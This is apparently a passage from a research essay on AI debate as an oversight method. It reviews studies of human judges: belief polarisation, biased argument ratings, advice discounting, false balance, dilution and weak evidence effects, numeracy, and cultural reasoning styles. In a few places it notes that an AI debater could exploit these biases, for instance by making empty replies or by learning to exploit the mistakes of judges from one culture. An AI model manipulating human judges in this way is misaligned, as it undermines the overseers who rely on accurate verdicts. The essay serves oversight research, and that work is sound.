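These researchers disagree less than they seem to. Wood and Porter tested for backfire after a correction, which is weak evidence about polarisation after two opposing arguments. Taber and Lodge tested for polarisation directly, but every student rated a balanced set of arguments, so their design can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of thinking for an hour about a subject the students cared about. Guess and Coppock had a comparison group, and their videos were livelier than descriptions of academic studies. They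 also found no backlash when they looked separately at people with extreme views on the minimum wage and the death penalty. But their death penalty experiment used single seven-point questions, which leave little room for strong supporters or opponents to become more extreme. Large polarisation seems uncommon when people read opposing arguments, but it may occur when they feel strongly and the arguments provoke them.

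### Why biased ratings need not mean diverging beliefs

Both sides of this dispute found biased ratings of evidence, including in experiments where beliefs did not polarise. According to the online appendix, someone can rate evidence as poor and still update on it. A judge who calls a study badly designed may still think its result is slightly more likely if its conclusion is true than if it is false, and that is enough to move her towards the conclusion.

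That explains why there is so little backfire, but it doesn't fully explain the lack of polarisation. In the earlier example, judges who gave unwelcome evidence half the likelihood ratio of welcome evidence ended up at 89% and 11%. Guess and Coppock's participants disagreed sharply about which study was more convincing, yet conflicting evidence moved both groups' belief in deterrence by about the same amount. Their ratings therefore probably exaggerated how differently they weighed the evidence. People who call an argument good may partly mean that they agree with it.

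In a 2026 article in *Cognition*, Deans-Browne and Singmann report that people's prior beliefs affect how they rate an argument's quality more than its actual quality does. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (2024), Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues gave 152 Americans the same kind of task. Participants first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, on a seven-point scale from extremely false to extremely true. They then read a 75-word argument for or against each claim and rated its quality on a six-point scale.

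Participants rated three kinds of argument. Good arguments gave evidence for their conclusion, inconsistent ones included a point for the opposite side partway through, and appeals to authority relied on somebody's endorsement, such as President Biden's support for abortion rights. On average, participants rated good arguments 0.79 points above inconsistent ones and 1.45 points above appeals to authority. Ratings differed more between people at opposite ends of the belief scale, by about 1.95 points.

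In an earlier version of the task, with a different mixture of fallacies, belief had about 2.5 times the effect of quality. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) again found a larger effect of belief among 112 participants, at 1.2 points compared with 0.68 for the difference between good and inconsistent arguments. This bias appeared even though participants were told to judge how well the evidence supported the conclusion. The bias is not only American, as *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar one among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

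The comparison between belief and quality sets the most committed believers against the most committed disbelievers, and most people are less far apart. The effect of quality also depends on how bad the experimenters made the bad arguments, and incoherent ones might have produced a larger gap. More encouragingly, although belief raised or lowered the ratings, participants distinguished good arguments from bad ones about equally well whether or not they agreed with the conclusion.

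Even so, a judge counts her prior belief twice if she scores an argument lower because its conclusion seems unlikely and then combines that score with the belief.

### Asking who argued better

The experiments on ratings are relevant when researchers ask a debate judge which side argued better, and the experiments on belief change are relevant when they ask how likely she thinks each answer is to be correct.

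The 2024 figures give a rough idea of how a judge would answer the first. For each step from the middle of the scale towards belief, participants rated an argument for the claim about 0.30 points higher and an argument against it about 0.35 points lower. Steps towards disbelief had the reverse effect. If the arguments were equally good, a judge at the end of the scale, three steps out, would favour her own side by 1.95 points. She would rate an appeal to authority on her side half a point above a good argument on the other. A judge one step from the middle would favour her side by only 0.65 points, and would rate the good argument 0.8 points higher. This assumes that a neutral judge would rate both sides equally, and that people compare two arguments the same way they rate them one at a time, which the experiment didn't test.

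Judges with strong and opposite beliefs should therefore often disagree about who argued better, even when they have learned the same things from the debate. Their beliefs should affect their verdicts most when the arguments are close in quality. That could be common in AI debates, because training improves both debaters, and the arguments of two skilled debaters are unlikely to differ in quality as much as a reasoned argument and a celebrity endorsement do.

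A judge who states credences should more often move towards the better-supported answer, whichever side she started on, but probably not as far as the arguments warrant. Her verdict may still be wrong, like that of the judge in the previous section whose credence in the correct answer rose only from 20% to 43%.

To see such an improvement, researchers need to measure the judge's credence before and after the debate. Asking her afterwards how much the debate changed her mind is not an adequate substitute, because that question made the students in the death penalty experiment look so polarised.

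## Compromise: when judges settle between two sides

Measuring a judge's credence before and after a debate shows how much it changed, but not why. Suppose she starts out 80% confident in one side, reads a debate that side clearly wins, and reports 55%. At least four responses to the debate could have produced that drop.

She may have averaged, which means treating each side's position as an estimate and picking a point between them, a habit that some psychologists link to East Asian ideas of a "middle way". She may have suspended judgment, because she couldn't tell who was right and used a number near 50% to express that. She may have shown false balance, which means treating unequal evidence as equal. Or she may still privately favour her side and have reported a cautious number in case she turned out to be wrong. A small change to the experiment can help to separate these:

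| Response | Test |
|---|---|
| Averaging | Make one side's figure more extreme without changing its arguments. Her answer follows the figure. |
| Suspending judgment | Offer "I can't tell" as an answer. She takes it. |
| False balance | Replace one side's strong argument with a weak one. Her answer barely changes. |
| Cautious reporting | Offer an even-money bet on either answer. She consistently backs the same side. |

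Averaging and false balance are forms of compromise. Suspending judgment can be reasonable, but a judge who learned nothing from the debate should return to the 80% she started with.

A judge who reports a probability closer to 50% than she believes makes the data unreliable, even though her belief hasn't changed. Scoring rules are supposed to prevent this, but the penalty can be small. Under the logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used, a judge who is 80% confident in an answer but reports 60% expects to lose about 0.13 points, less than she would lose by asking for three more rounds of debate.

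### What people do with someone else's estimate

Much of the research on averaging concerns advice about quantities. A person estimates the number of calories in an orange, for example, then sees someone else's estimate and can revise her own. Researchers measure how far she moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If she first says 40, the adviser says 80 and she settles on 52, she has moved 12 calories across a gap of 40, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she averaged the two estimates, and 1 means she adopted the adviser's. A group's average weight can be 0.3 even if nobody moved 30% of the way, because some people may have split the difference while others kept their first estimate.

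People usually give their own estimate too much weight. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this egocentric discounting, and *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in this field. It persists with several advisers. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007) reports that people gained substantially from the advice, but less than they could have. According to Yaniv and colleagues (2012), the total weight people give to other opinions is about the same whether there are two, four or eight.

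People may discount others' opinions because they know the reasons only for their own, which is one explanation that Yaniv and colleagues discuss. If so, discounting should be weaker in a debate, where both sides have to give their reasons.

How much weight advice deserves depends on the adviser. *Context of advice* points out that when the adviser is an expert, even an equal split between the adviser's opinion and one's own gives the advice too little weight. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting advice. People in these experiments would earn more if they took more advice, but outside the laboratory, trusting too easily can do serious harm. A debate judge has good reason to be wary, because when experimenters assign the sides, one of her two advisers always argues for a wrong answer.

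These experiments give little support to the idea that people are naturally drawn to the middle. When people have their own estimate, their usual mistake is under-reaction, or staying too close to that estimate.

### Why averaging works for quantities but not for verdicts

Averaging is usually the most successful strategy for estimates, according to *Seeking advice*, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the orange has 65 calories. Estimates of 40 and 80 are off by 25 and 15, but their average, 60, is off by only 5. If the orange has 90 calories, both estimates are too low, so nothing cancels and the average is off by 30, halfway between the errors of 50 and 10. Averaging therefore never does worse than picking an estimate at random does on average, and it does better whenever the truth lies between the two. Choosing one estimate does better only if a person can usually tell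 which is more accurate.

A yes-or-no question takes away this advantage. In the bridge debate, one side argued for a limit of 40 tonnes and the other for 25. The rust survey covered either the road bridge or the footbridge, so the limit was either 40 tonnes or 25. No document supported the average, 32.5 tonnes, and an official who relied on it would have let the 30-tonne crane cross even if the rust was real.

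The same problem appears if the judge averages the answers themselves. If yes counts as 100% and no as 0%, the average is 50% in every debate. One side is exactly right, so it has no error to cancel the other side's. A judge who always reports 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better), while one who picks the right side 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in that choice scores 0.24. Even a slight ability to tell which side is right is therefore worth using.

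Averaging several people's honest credences can help because their mistakes may be independent, but debaters with assigned sides aren't giving honest credences. A middle answer may also be correct if the truth can lie between the two answers, though experimenters usually choose questions where it can't.

### False balance

A judge can also end up near the middle without averaging, because she has heard from one advocate on each side. Critics of journalism call it false balance when coverage gives a fringe view the same prominence as an expert consensus. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) tested whether such coverage still misleads people who know exactly how many experts are on each side.

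In Koehler's first experiments, participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Critics had mostly praised five of the films and were divided about the other five. Some participants also read excerpts from the most positive and the most negative review of each film, and Koehler told them how he had chosen these. These participants should have given the excerpts little weight, since the counts already included both reviews.

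The excerpts made participants slightly worse at separating the good films from the mediocre ones, by 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations in two versions of the experiment. A third version made sure participants read each excerpt by having them rate it before estimating the film's score, and the difference rose to 0.59. In that version, participants who read excerpts gave the good films an average of 84.0, compared with 88.9 for those who saw only the counts. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. These shifts are small, and the loss of accuracy was statistically significant only in the first version. But the counts made the task easy, and debate judges usually don't have comparable information.

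Koehler then ran an experiment on economics with 402 participants. It was closer to a debate because the experts agreed or disagreed with a statement. For example, 93% of a panel of economists agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. Participants saw the percentages for one of four such statements, and some also read one comment from each side.

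When the economists largely agreed, the pair of comments made participants think there was less agreement and made them less inclined to consider it enough to guide government policy. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference. The order of the comments affected only the answers to the policy question. On a five-point scale, participants gave the agreement a rating of 3.25 as a basis for policy when the supporting comment came first and 2.87 when the opposing comment came first.

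Koehler's results show that people can know how a comment was selected and still give it too much weight. A debate judge could make the same mistake with an assigned advocate. But Koehler asked people what the experts thought, so his results don't show that readers changed their own minds about carbon taxes.

Koehler suggests several possible causes. People may fail to allow for how the comments were selected. Seeing two positions may lead them to divide opinion into two camps and start from an even split, or the conflict itself may make them feel uncertain. These causes suggest different remedies. If people start from an even split, for example, journalists could show comments in proportion to the number of experts on each side, but a debate can't do this without giving up its format.

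Readers of climate coverage gave less weight to climate change deniers when they saw a statement emphasising the expert consensus, according to research described in Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. A debater can cite a consensus if one exists, but debate is most useful on questions where experts have not yet reached one.

### How weak evidence dilutes strong evidence

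The fourth cause Koehler considered is the dilution effect, in which irrelevant or weak information reduces the influence of strong information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) named the effect. In their experiments, people predicted how someone would behave from a useful fact, such as a group the person belonged to. Their predictions became less extreme when they also received details irrelevant to the behaviour.

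An experiment by Shanteau (1975) shows the effect more precisely, because probability theory gives the right answer. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2013) describe the procedure in *Dilution Effects in Perceptual Information Integration*. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, putting each back before drawing the next, and participants estimated the probability that the beads came from the mostly white box.

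| Beads drawn so far | Average estimate | Correct estimate, if the boxes were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Two white | 69.3% | 84% |
| Three white, one red | 64.0% | 84% |
| Four white, two red | 60.6% | 84% |

A white bead followed by a red one is equally likely from either box, so each added pair has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change participants' confidence. Participants under-reacted to the first two beads, then became less confident after each added pair. If judges treat arguments in the same way, a debater with no good reply can lower their confidence in the other side by making several empty replies.

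Koehler thought dilution was a less likely explanation for his results, because reading two typical reviews that didn't conflict hadn't made participants significantly worse at telling the films apart. This is weak evidence, since the group that read typical reviews fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either.

Dilution affects choices as well as stated probabilities. Hotaling and colleagues blended two men's faces by computer and asked 19 students which man's family each blend belonged to. When both the top and bottom halves pointed to the right family but one did so more strongly, the students were often less accurate with both halves than with the stronger half alone, especially when the other half was weak. Moving the halves apart, so that they no longer formed a normal face, made the effect larger. But students were more accurate with two weak halves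 than with one. Simple averaging can't explain this, because the average of two equally weak pieces of evidence is no stronger than either.

Researchers disagree about whether dilution is a mistake in combining evidence. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart argue that the extra details in the 1981 experiments made the person described seem a less typical member of the group. They could remove or reverse the effect by changing how typical the details were. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rules of ordinary conversation, in which people assume that what they are told is relevant. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, which asked participants to judge likelihood ratios directly, also challenges the view that people combine evidence badly. The conversational explanation may not fully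 apply to debate, where a judge has good reason to suspect that a losing side is padding its argument.

A debater can also weaken its own case by adding weak arguments. Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, asked people in Germany to rate local projects and a health check on a five-point scale after reading arguments in favour. A railway project scored 3.75 when the only argument was that it would save passengers 30 minutes. Adding three weak arguments, such as a less curvy route, lowered the score to 3.47. The health check scored 3.56 with one strong argument, 3.11 with three clearly weak ones added, and 4.07 when the extra arguments were moderately good. So people don't always average the strength of the arguments, and an additional argument can help if it is good enough. In these experiments the weak arguments always came first and the topics mattered little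 to the participants, so the results may differ for a judge who cares about the question.

### A strong argument and a weak reply

In the bridge debate, suppose the official is at 50% when the first debater shows her the title page proving that the rust survey covered the footbridge. She treats this as 9-to-1 evidence that the crane may cross and moves to 90%. The second debater replies that title pages are sometimes wrong. It could have made this reply whether the title page was right or wrong, so taken at face value the reply has a likelihood ratio of 1. She should stay at 90%, but she reasons that both sides have made a point and drops to 70%.

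Researchers could detect this by showing some judges the title page alone and others the title page with the reply. If the second group gives lower probabilities, the reply moved them without giving them a reason. Researchers would miss this effect if they asked only for verdicts, because a pull towards 50% can't by itself take a judge past 50%, so the official would still let the crane cross.

Suppose the second debater then makes another argument, which is misleading but sounds like 3-to-1 evidence against crossing. A judge at 90% would fall to 75% and still say yes. The official, starting from 70%, would fall to 44% and say no, so the empty reply would have helped to reverse her verdict even though it contained no evidence.

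She could also have counted the weak reply against the second debater, because that debater would have named a real flaw in the title page if it had found one. If such a weak reply is twice as likely when the crane can safely cross as when it can't, her confidence that it can should rise from 90% to 95%.

Many people do reason this way. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, tested this with a game in which two contestants see five sticks hidden from the judge, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant tries to convince the judge that the sticks' average length is above five inches, and the other that it is below. Each may reveal one stick. A six-inch stick revealed by the contestant arguing for "longer" is slightly above five inches, but it also suggests that the contestant had nothing longer to show.

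Before judging, the 723 participants said which stick they would expect each contestant to reveal. About two thirds expected the strongest one. When these participants saw a weak stick, their belief in that contestant's claim averaged 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. The average among the other participants was 50.1. Participants made these judgments after seeing one stick, before the other contestant had replied. Barnett and colleagues measured expectations without manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made.

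The result suggests telling debate judges that each side is trying to make its best case, so that they count a weak reply against the debater who made it. Judges would be wrong to do this early in a debate, when the debater may be saving a stronger point for the next round. They would also be wrong to do it when the debater defending the right answer argues badly, because they would mistake its lack of skill for evidence that its answer is wrong.

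## Which individuals polarise and which compromise

People can respond to the same evidence in very different ways, as participants did in the stick game. If a short test could predict who will polarise and who will compromise, researchers could use it to choose debate judges. A well-known experiment suggests that the most able people can be the most divided on political questions. Choosing able judges, who should be better at following the arguments, may therefore not prevent polarisation.

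### Numeracy

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the numeracy of 1,111 American adults, meaning their ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then read a table of results from an invented study. In one version, the study compared crime in cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with crime in cities that had not. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates the problem with these figures:

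| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the cities with gun control did better. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two shortcuts would give the wrong answer. One is to look only at the cities with gun control, where crime rose in far more than it fell in. The other is to compare the 223 cities with gun control where crime rose with the 107 without it, ignoring that the table includes more cities with gun control. In other versions, they swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer, or presented the numbers as results from a skin cream trial.

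Overall, 59% of participants got the answer wrong. More numerate people did better on the skin cream question, but only 48% of those in the top half of the numeracy scale were right, rising to 75% only in about the top tenth. Liberals and conservatives did equally well.

On the gun ban question, participants were more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. This advantage was 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy (three correct answers on the numeracy test) and 45 points among people with high numeracy (seven correct answers).

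Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people stand to lose. One person's opinion about gun laws has no effect on crime, but the wrong opinion can lose her the trust of her friends. She stops at the shortcut's answer if she likes it, but has a reason to look harder if she doesn't. If she is numerate, looking harder will lead her to the mistake. Numeracy therefore helped people mainly when they liked the correct answer. The participants had no opposing debater to point out the percentages.

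The difference between 25 and 45 points was also imprecise, with a margin of error of 16 points, and most attempts to reproduce it have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) cites one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The success, *I'll See It When I Believe It* (Nurse and Grant, 2019), used data about climate change and an Australian sample. One of the failures, *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), found that people favoured answers that suited their politics but did not find that numerate people did so more.

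Kahan objected to the word "failed". In an email reprinted in the blog post *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told Ballarini and Sloman that their sample differed too much from his in size and in its range of numeracy and political views. The objection is reasonable because a small study can easily miss a difference that was estimated imprecisely even in Kahan's sample of 1,111 people.

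Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own experiment to address it. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original authors had confirmed that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. Participants did show a bias, as they were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped people just as much when the answer was unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the bias was actually smaller among the more numerate half (2 points) than among the less numerate half (19 points), although this difference was not statistically significant.

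Two other experiments are closer to a debate, because each participant saw two studies with opposite results. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2021), in *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, showed 417 Americans one study that supported mask mandates in schools and one that didn't. Participants' ratings followed their existing attitudes, but less closely among the more numerate. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people were better at identifying what the two studies had found. It was unclear whether numeracy also weakened the influence of their attitudes.

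The evidence now favours the simpler view that numerate people read data better, whichever side it supports.

### Reflective thinking

Surveys still show that the most able people on opposite sides are often the furthest apart. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey that followed 1,267 Americans from February to July 2020 and measured their numeracy and vocabulary. But such surveys can't show how people respond to an argument. Able people might have read more of what their own side was publishing.

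Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Bayesian or biased?*, measured the response directly. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. In a well-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10.

Participants also rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under President Trump. After each rating they saw a signal, the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be accurate two times in three. This gives a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, so someone who started at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%. Participants later rated every statement again. In a second experiment, participants estimated the signals' accuracy themselves, and Tappin and colleagues used those estimates to calculate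 what each person's final ratings should have been.

People with higher reflection scores finished closer to Bayes' rule, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.20 among 492 people in the first experiment and 0.18 among 992 in the second. In a random pair of participants, the one with the higher reflection score would therefore be closer to Bayes' rule about 60% of the time. When Tappin and colleagues measured closeness by a ratio instead of a difference, this figure fell to about 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

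The experiments also show that comparing people with each other can easily mislead. Compared with low scorers, high scorers gave more weight to signals that suited their party than to signals that didn't, which looks like the pattern Kahan and colleagues described. In the first experiment, though, high scorers were close to Bayes' rule for both kinds of signal, and the difference arose mainly because low scorers moved too little on welcome signals and too far on unwelcome ones. Tappin and colleagues make a similar criticism of Taber and Lodge, who found that politically knowledgeable students became more extreme but had no benchmark for how far an unbiased student should have moved.

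These results may not carry over fully to debate. A debate judge has to work out how strong an argument is, whereas these participants saw a single word with no reasons. The statements were partisan, but none concerned an issue as entrenched as gun control, where bias may be stronger.

### Prior belief or political motive

Suppose a Republican thinks that gun bans increase crime, and sees a table suggesting that they reduce it. She checks the figures carefully for mistakes. She may be protecting her political identity, or she may have read several articles that found bans increase crime, and reasonably suspect that the table contains an error. Both explanations predict that she will check this table, but accept one showing that bans increase crime without checking it.

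*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* argues that this problem affects the standard experiments in the field. When experimenters swap the column headings, they change both whether the result suits a participant's politics and whether it fits what she already believes.

The two explanations predict different responses from a Republican who thinks that gun bans reduce crime. She should resist a table that supports bans if she is protecting her identity, but accept it if she is relying on her prior belief. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, used this kind of difference in three studies by measuring people's factual beliefs and controlling for them statistically. Political identity still affected people's reasoning, but the effect was no stronger in cognitively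 sophisticated people. Sophistication did seem to strengthen the effect of prior beliefs.

Even that second finding is uncertain. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs, and found that participants were about 8 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their politics and 6 points more likely when it matched their beliefs. Numeracy did not significantly change either effect. Because a short question measures a belief only roughly, some of what looks like an effect of identity may still come from beliefs, even after controlling for them.

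Whether polarisation comes from political identity or from prior beliefs affects which debates should worry us. Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become symbols of political loyalty, and that Americans don't divide along party lines over whether antibiotics work. If political identity were the only cause, most questions about an AI system's work would therefore be safe, but prior beliefs can interfere with judgement on any question the judge has a view on. The road official who is certain that old bridges are unsafe has no political reason to think so, yet that belief could still affect how the official judges a debate about them.

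### Open-mindedness and the need for closure

A judge's attitude to thinking might matter more than her ability. Questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking measure how far people agree that they should look for evidence against their own beliefs and change their minds in response to it. Kahan and Corbin (2016) found that Americans with higher scores were more divided over climate change, even though people who agree with these principles ought to be good at taking in opposing arguments. Like the other surveys, theirs measured what people already believed, so it doesn't show that open-minded people would respond badly to a debate. It does suggest caution about choosing judges by what they say about their own thinking.

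*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* found that need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking hard, made no difference to how much people's attitudes influenced their judgments of the two studies.

Need for closure is the desire for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity. In experiments by Kruglanski, Webster and Klem (1993), a high need for closure made people harder to persuade if they already had the information to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they didn't. A judge with this trait might accept the first good case she hears on an unfamiliar question, but dismiss an equally good case on a question she thinks she has settled. Her need-for-closure score is of little use unless researchers also know her starting credence.

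### Choosing or averaging

These traits mostly concern polarisation and resistance to evidence. Research on advice is more informative about compromise. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people given another person's estimate mainly either chose between it and their own or averaged the two. They tended to choose, though most would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

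As with the weight people give to advice, a group's average can hide this difference. Suppose ten judges start at 80%, and after a debate their average credence is 50%. All ten may be at 50%, which would look like compromise, or five may have stayed at 80% while the other five sided with the opposing debater and moved to 20%. In the second case nobody is in the middle, so training the judges to resist compromise would be misdirected.

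Researchers can tell these groups apart by each judge's credence. They need to observe a judge over many debates to know whether she habitually compromises, because the same person may choose one side on one question and average the two on the next. Soll and Larrick's finding that most people would do better to average applies to quantities, not to verdicts.

### Selecting and training judges

A reflection test that picks the better of two people 60% of the time could slightly improve a large pool of judges, but it is a poor way to choose an individual. Practice debates with known answers should work better. If one judge is right 80% of the time and another 70%, the first will get more verdicts right in about 85% of comparisons based on 50 debates each. Judging 50 debates takes a lot of time, and skill on practice questions may not carry over to other subjects. But practice debates measure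 the skill researchers want, while reflection is only loosely related to it.

Judges' numeracy is worth testing when a debate depends on data. The pass mark should be high, because in Kahan and colleagues' study only participants who scored in about the top tenth could read a neutral table reliably. Even if the original finding about numeracy were correct, choosing numerate judges would not make verdicts less accurate on average. But their remaining mistakes would more often favour their own side, so judges who shared the same politics would tend to make the same mistakes.

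Researchers should also ask judges what they think about the question itself, since party membership is a crude substitute. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that some conservatives strongly support climate policies and some liberals strongly oppose them, so political identity is a poor predictor of these people's bias. Researchers who know each judge's view can avoid judges with strong opinions, or recruit equal numbers from each side.

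The case for training is weaker, because most of this evidence comes from comparing people who already differed. Practising bat-and-ball puzzles may improve a judge's test score without improving her verdicts. Teaching a specific skill, such as comparing percentages instead of raw counts, seems more promising. Researchers would need to check the results on new debates, with some judges starting on each side. Otherwise, they might teach a judge who compromises to be more decisive, but in doing so move her further towards what she already believed.

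## Do cultures differ in how they handle contradiction?

People from different cultures may respond differently to contradictory arguments. In *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, Peng and Nisbett (1999) claim that Chinese people look for a middle way between two opposing views, while Americans decide that one is right and become more extreme. If debate judges do the same, an AI system trained on verdicts from one country might learn to exploit mistakes that judges elsewhere rarely make. But several later experiments failed to find this difference. The best-supported cultural differences are in how people see themselves and whether they expect things to change, which may have little to do with how they judge a debate.

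### Dialectical thinking

According to Peng and Nisbett, a person can respond to two contradictory claims in four ways: ignore the contradiction, distrust both claims, choose between them, or accept that each is partly true. They call choosing "differentiation" and accepting both in part "dialectical thinking".

They trace dialectical thinking to three ideas in Chinese tradition: that the world is always changing, that everything therefore contains contradictions, and that nothing makes sense in isolation. They trace differentiation to Aristotle's logic, in which a statement must be either true or false, but not both. Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) made this contrast part of a broader theory that East Asians pay more attention to context and Westerners rely more on categories and formal rules.

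A debate judge needs to apply Aristotle's rule that contradictory claims can't both be true, because experimenters usually choose answers that can't both be right. She also has to count a contradiction heavily against the debater who makes it, because the case for debate is that a liar will eventually contradict something the judge can check.

### Proverbs, conflicts and forms of argument

Peng and Nisbett ran five studies, beginning with proverbs. About 12% of the proverbs in a Chinese collection contained a contradiction, compared with fewer than 3% in an American one. One of their examples is "Too humble is half proud". At the University of Michigan, 41 students from Taiwan and 70 white American students rated a sample from both collections for how familiar, understandable and likeable the proverbs were, and how often they used them. The Taiwanese students preferred Chinese proverbs with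 contradictions to Chinese proverbs without them, while the American students showed the opposite preference among American proverbs.

Each group might have preferred what it had grown up with, so the second study used Yiddish proverbs, which were unfamiliar to both groups. The raters were 32 Chinese and 34 American graduate students in the natural sciences. The Chinese students liked the contradictory proverbs more than the Americans did, and the groups didn't differ on the others.

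The same 66 students then wrote about two everyday conflicts. In one, adult daughters were rejecting their mothers' values. In the other, college students complained that tests and grades had taken the fun out of learning. Peng and Nisbett counted an answer as dialectical if it considered both sides and looked for a compromise. For the family conflict, 72% of the Chinese answers were dialectical, compared with 26% of the American ones. For the college conflict, about half of the Chinese answers were dialectical, compared with 12% of the American ones.

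These preferences are very different from judgments of evidence, and a compromise between a mother and her daughter may well be the best outcome. The fourth study is more relevant to debate. The students read two arguments that heavier objects don't fall faster than lighter ones. In Galileo's argument, a light object is joined to the underside of a heavy one. If heavier objects fall faster, the pair should fall faster than the heavy object alone because it weighs more, but it should also fall more slowly because the light object acts as a brake. It can't do both, so the assumption must be wrong. The dialectical argument is that Aristotle ignored surrounding conditions such as the wind. The students also read a pair of arguments for the existence of God. For each pair, they chose which argument was more persuasive and which they liked more.

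On average, Chinese students picked the dialectical argument in 2.22 of these four choices (56%), and Americans in 1.56 (39%). Galileo's argument shows that the other side's claim leads to a contradiction, as an honest debater often has to do. Judges who found this unconvincing would be bad for debate. But a difference of 17 percentage points, based on two topics, is a difference in emphasis, and many students in each group preferred the type of argument that was more popular in the other group.

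### Two research findings that seem to conflict

The fifth study most resembles a debate. Peng and Nisbett gave 102 students at the University of Michigan and 136 at Beijing University short descriptions of research on five topics, with two apparently conflicting findings on each. In one pair, a social psychologist asserted that young adults who feel close to their families have more satisfying relationships, and a developmental psychologist asserted that children with weaker family ties are generally more mature. Some students read only one finding from each pair, some read only the other, and the rest read both. All of them rated, from 1 to 9, how strongly they believed each finding they read.

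The ratings from students who had read only one finding showed which finding in each pair was more plausible, and the Americans and the Chinese agreed on all five topics.

Bayes' rule shows what should happen when someone reads both. Suppose that exactly one of two claims is true, and that a reader gives the first a 60% chance. Two studies, one for each claim, are equally strong, and each is 2-to-1 evidence for its claim. If she reads only the study for the first claim, her credence in that claim should rise to 75%. If she reads only the study for the second, her credence in the second should rise from 40% to 57%. If she reads both, they cancel out and she should be back at 60% and 40%. Each claim should therefore look less likely to people who have read both studies than to people who have read only the study supporting it. Neither group of students followed this pattern:

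| Change in belief from reading both findings instead of one | More plausible finding | Less plausible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, if only one can be true | Falls | Falls |
| American students | Rises | No change |
| Chinese students | Falls | Rises |

The Americans became more confident in the plausible finding after reading evidence against it. The Chinese students were right to become less confident in the plausible finding, but they also became more confident in the implausible one, although they had just read a better-supported alternative. Peng and Nisbett accept that both groups made a mistake. The Chinese mistake resembles false balance, since these students treated unequal claims as roughly equal.

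Peng and Nisbett use "polarized" to mean that the Americans' ratings of two findings moved apart. The study didn't test whether students moved further apart from each other, because it didn't divide them by what they already believed. The American result would still be worrying if it applied to debates, because two judges who start on opposite sides will move further apart if each becomes more confident in the answer that seemed likelier at first.

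Other evidence casts doubt on the American half of the result. Peng and Nisbett compare it to the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues, but Guess and Coppock found no sign of polarisation when they ran a version of that experiment with a comparison group.

The materials also make the fifth study hard to apply to debate. Peng and Nisbett deliberately chose findings that only seemed to conflict, so that students could reasonably find some truth in both. Close families could help people's relationships, and less dependent children could also be more mature. If both findings can be true, a student who accepts both hasn't accepted a contradiction. Reading one finding then gives less reason to doubt the other, but still no obvious reason to believe it more strongly.

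Some of the change may also come from how the students used the scale. Someone who rates two findings together may use the numbers to rank them, and give the better one an 8 instead of a 7 without believing it more strongly. That could explain the American result. Chance may have contributed to the Chinese result, because Peng and Nisbett used the same ratings to decide which finding was more plausible and to measure how plausible it was. The higher of two imprecise averages is likely to be a little too high, so the gap between them tends to shrink when different people give the ratings. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, since both groups put all five pairs in the same order.

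### Explanations other than culture

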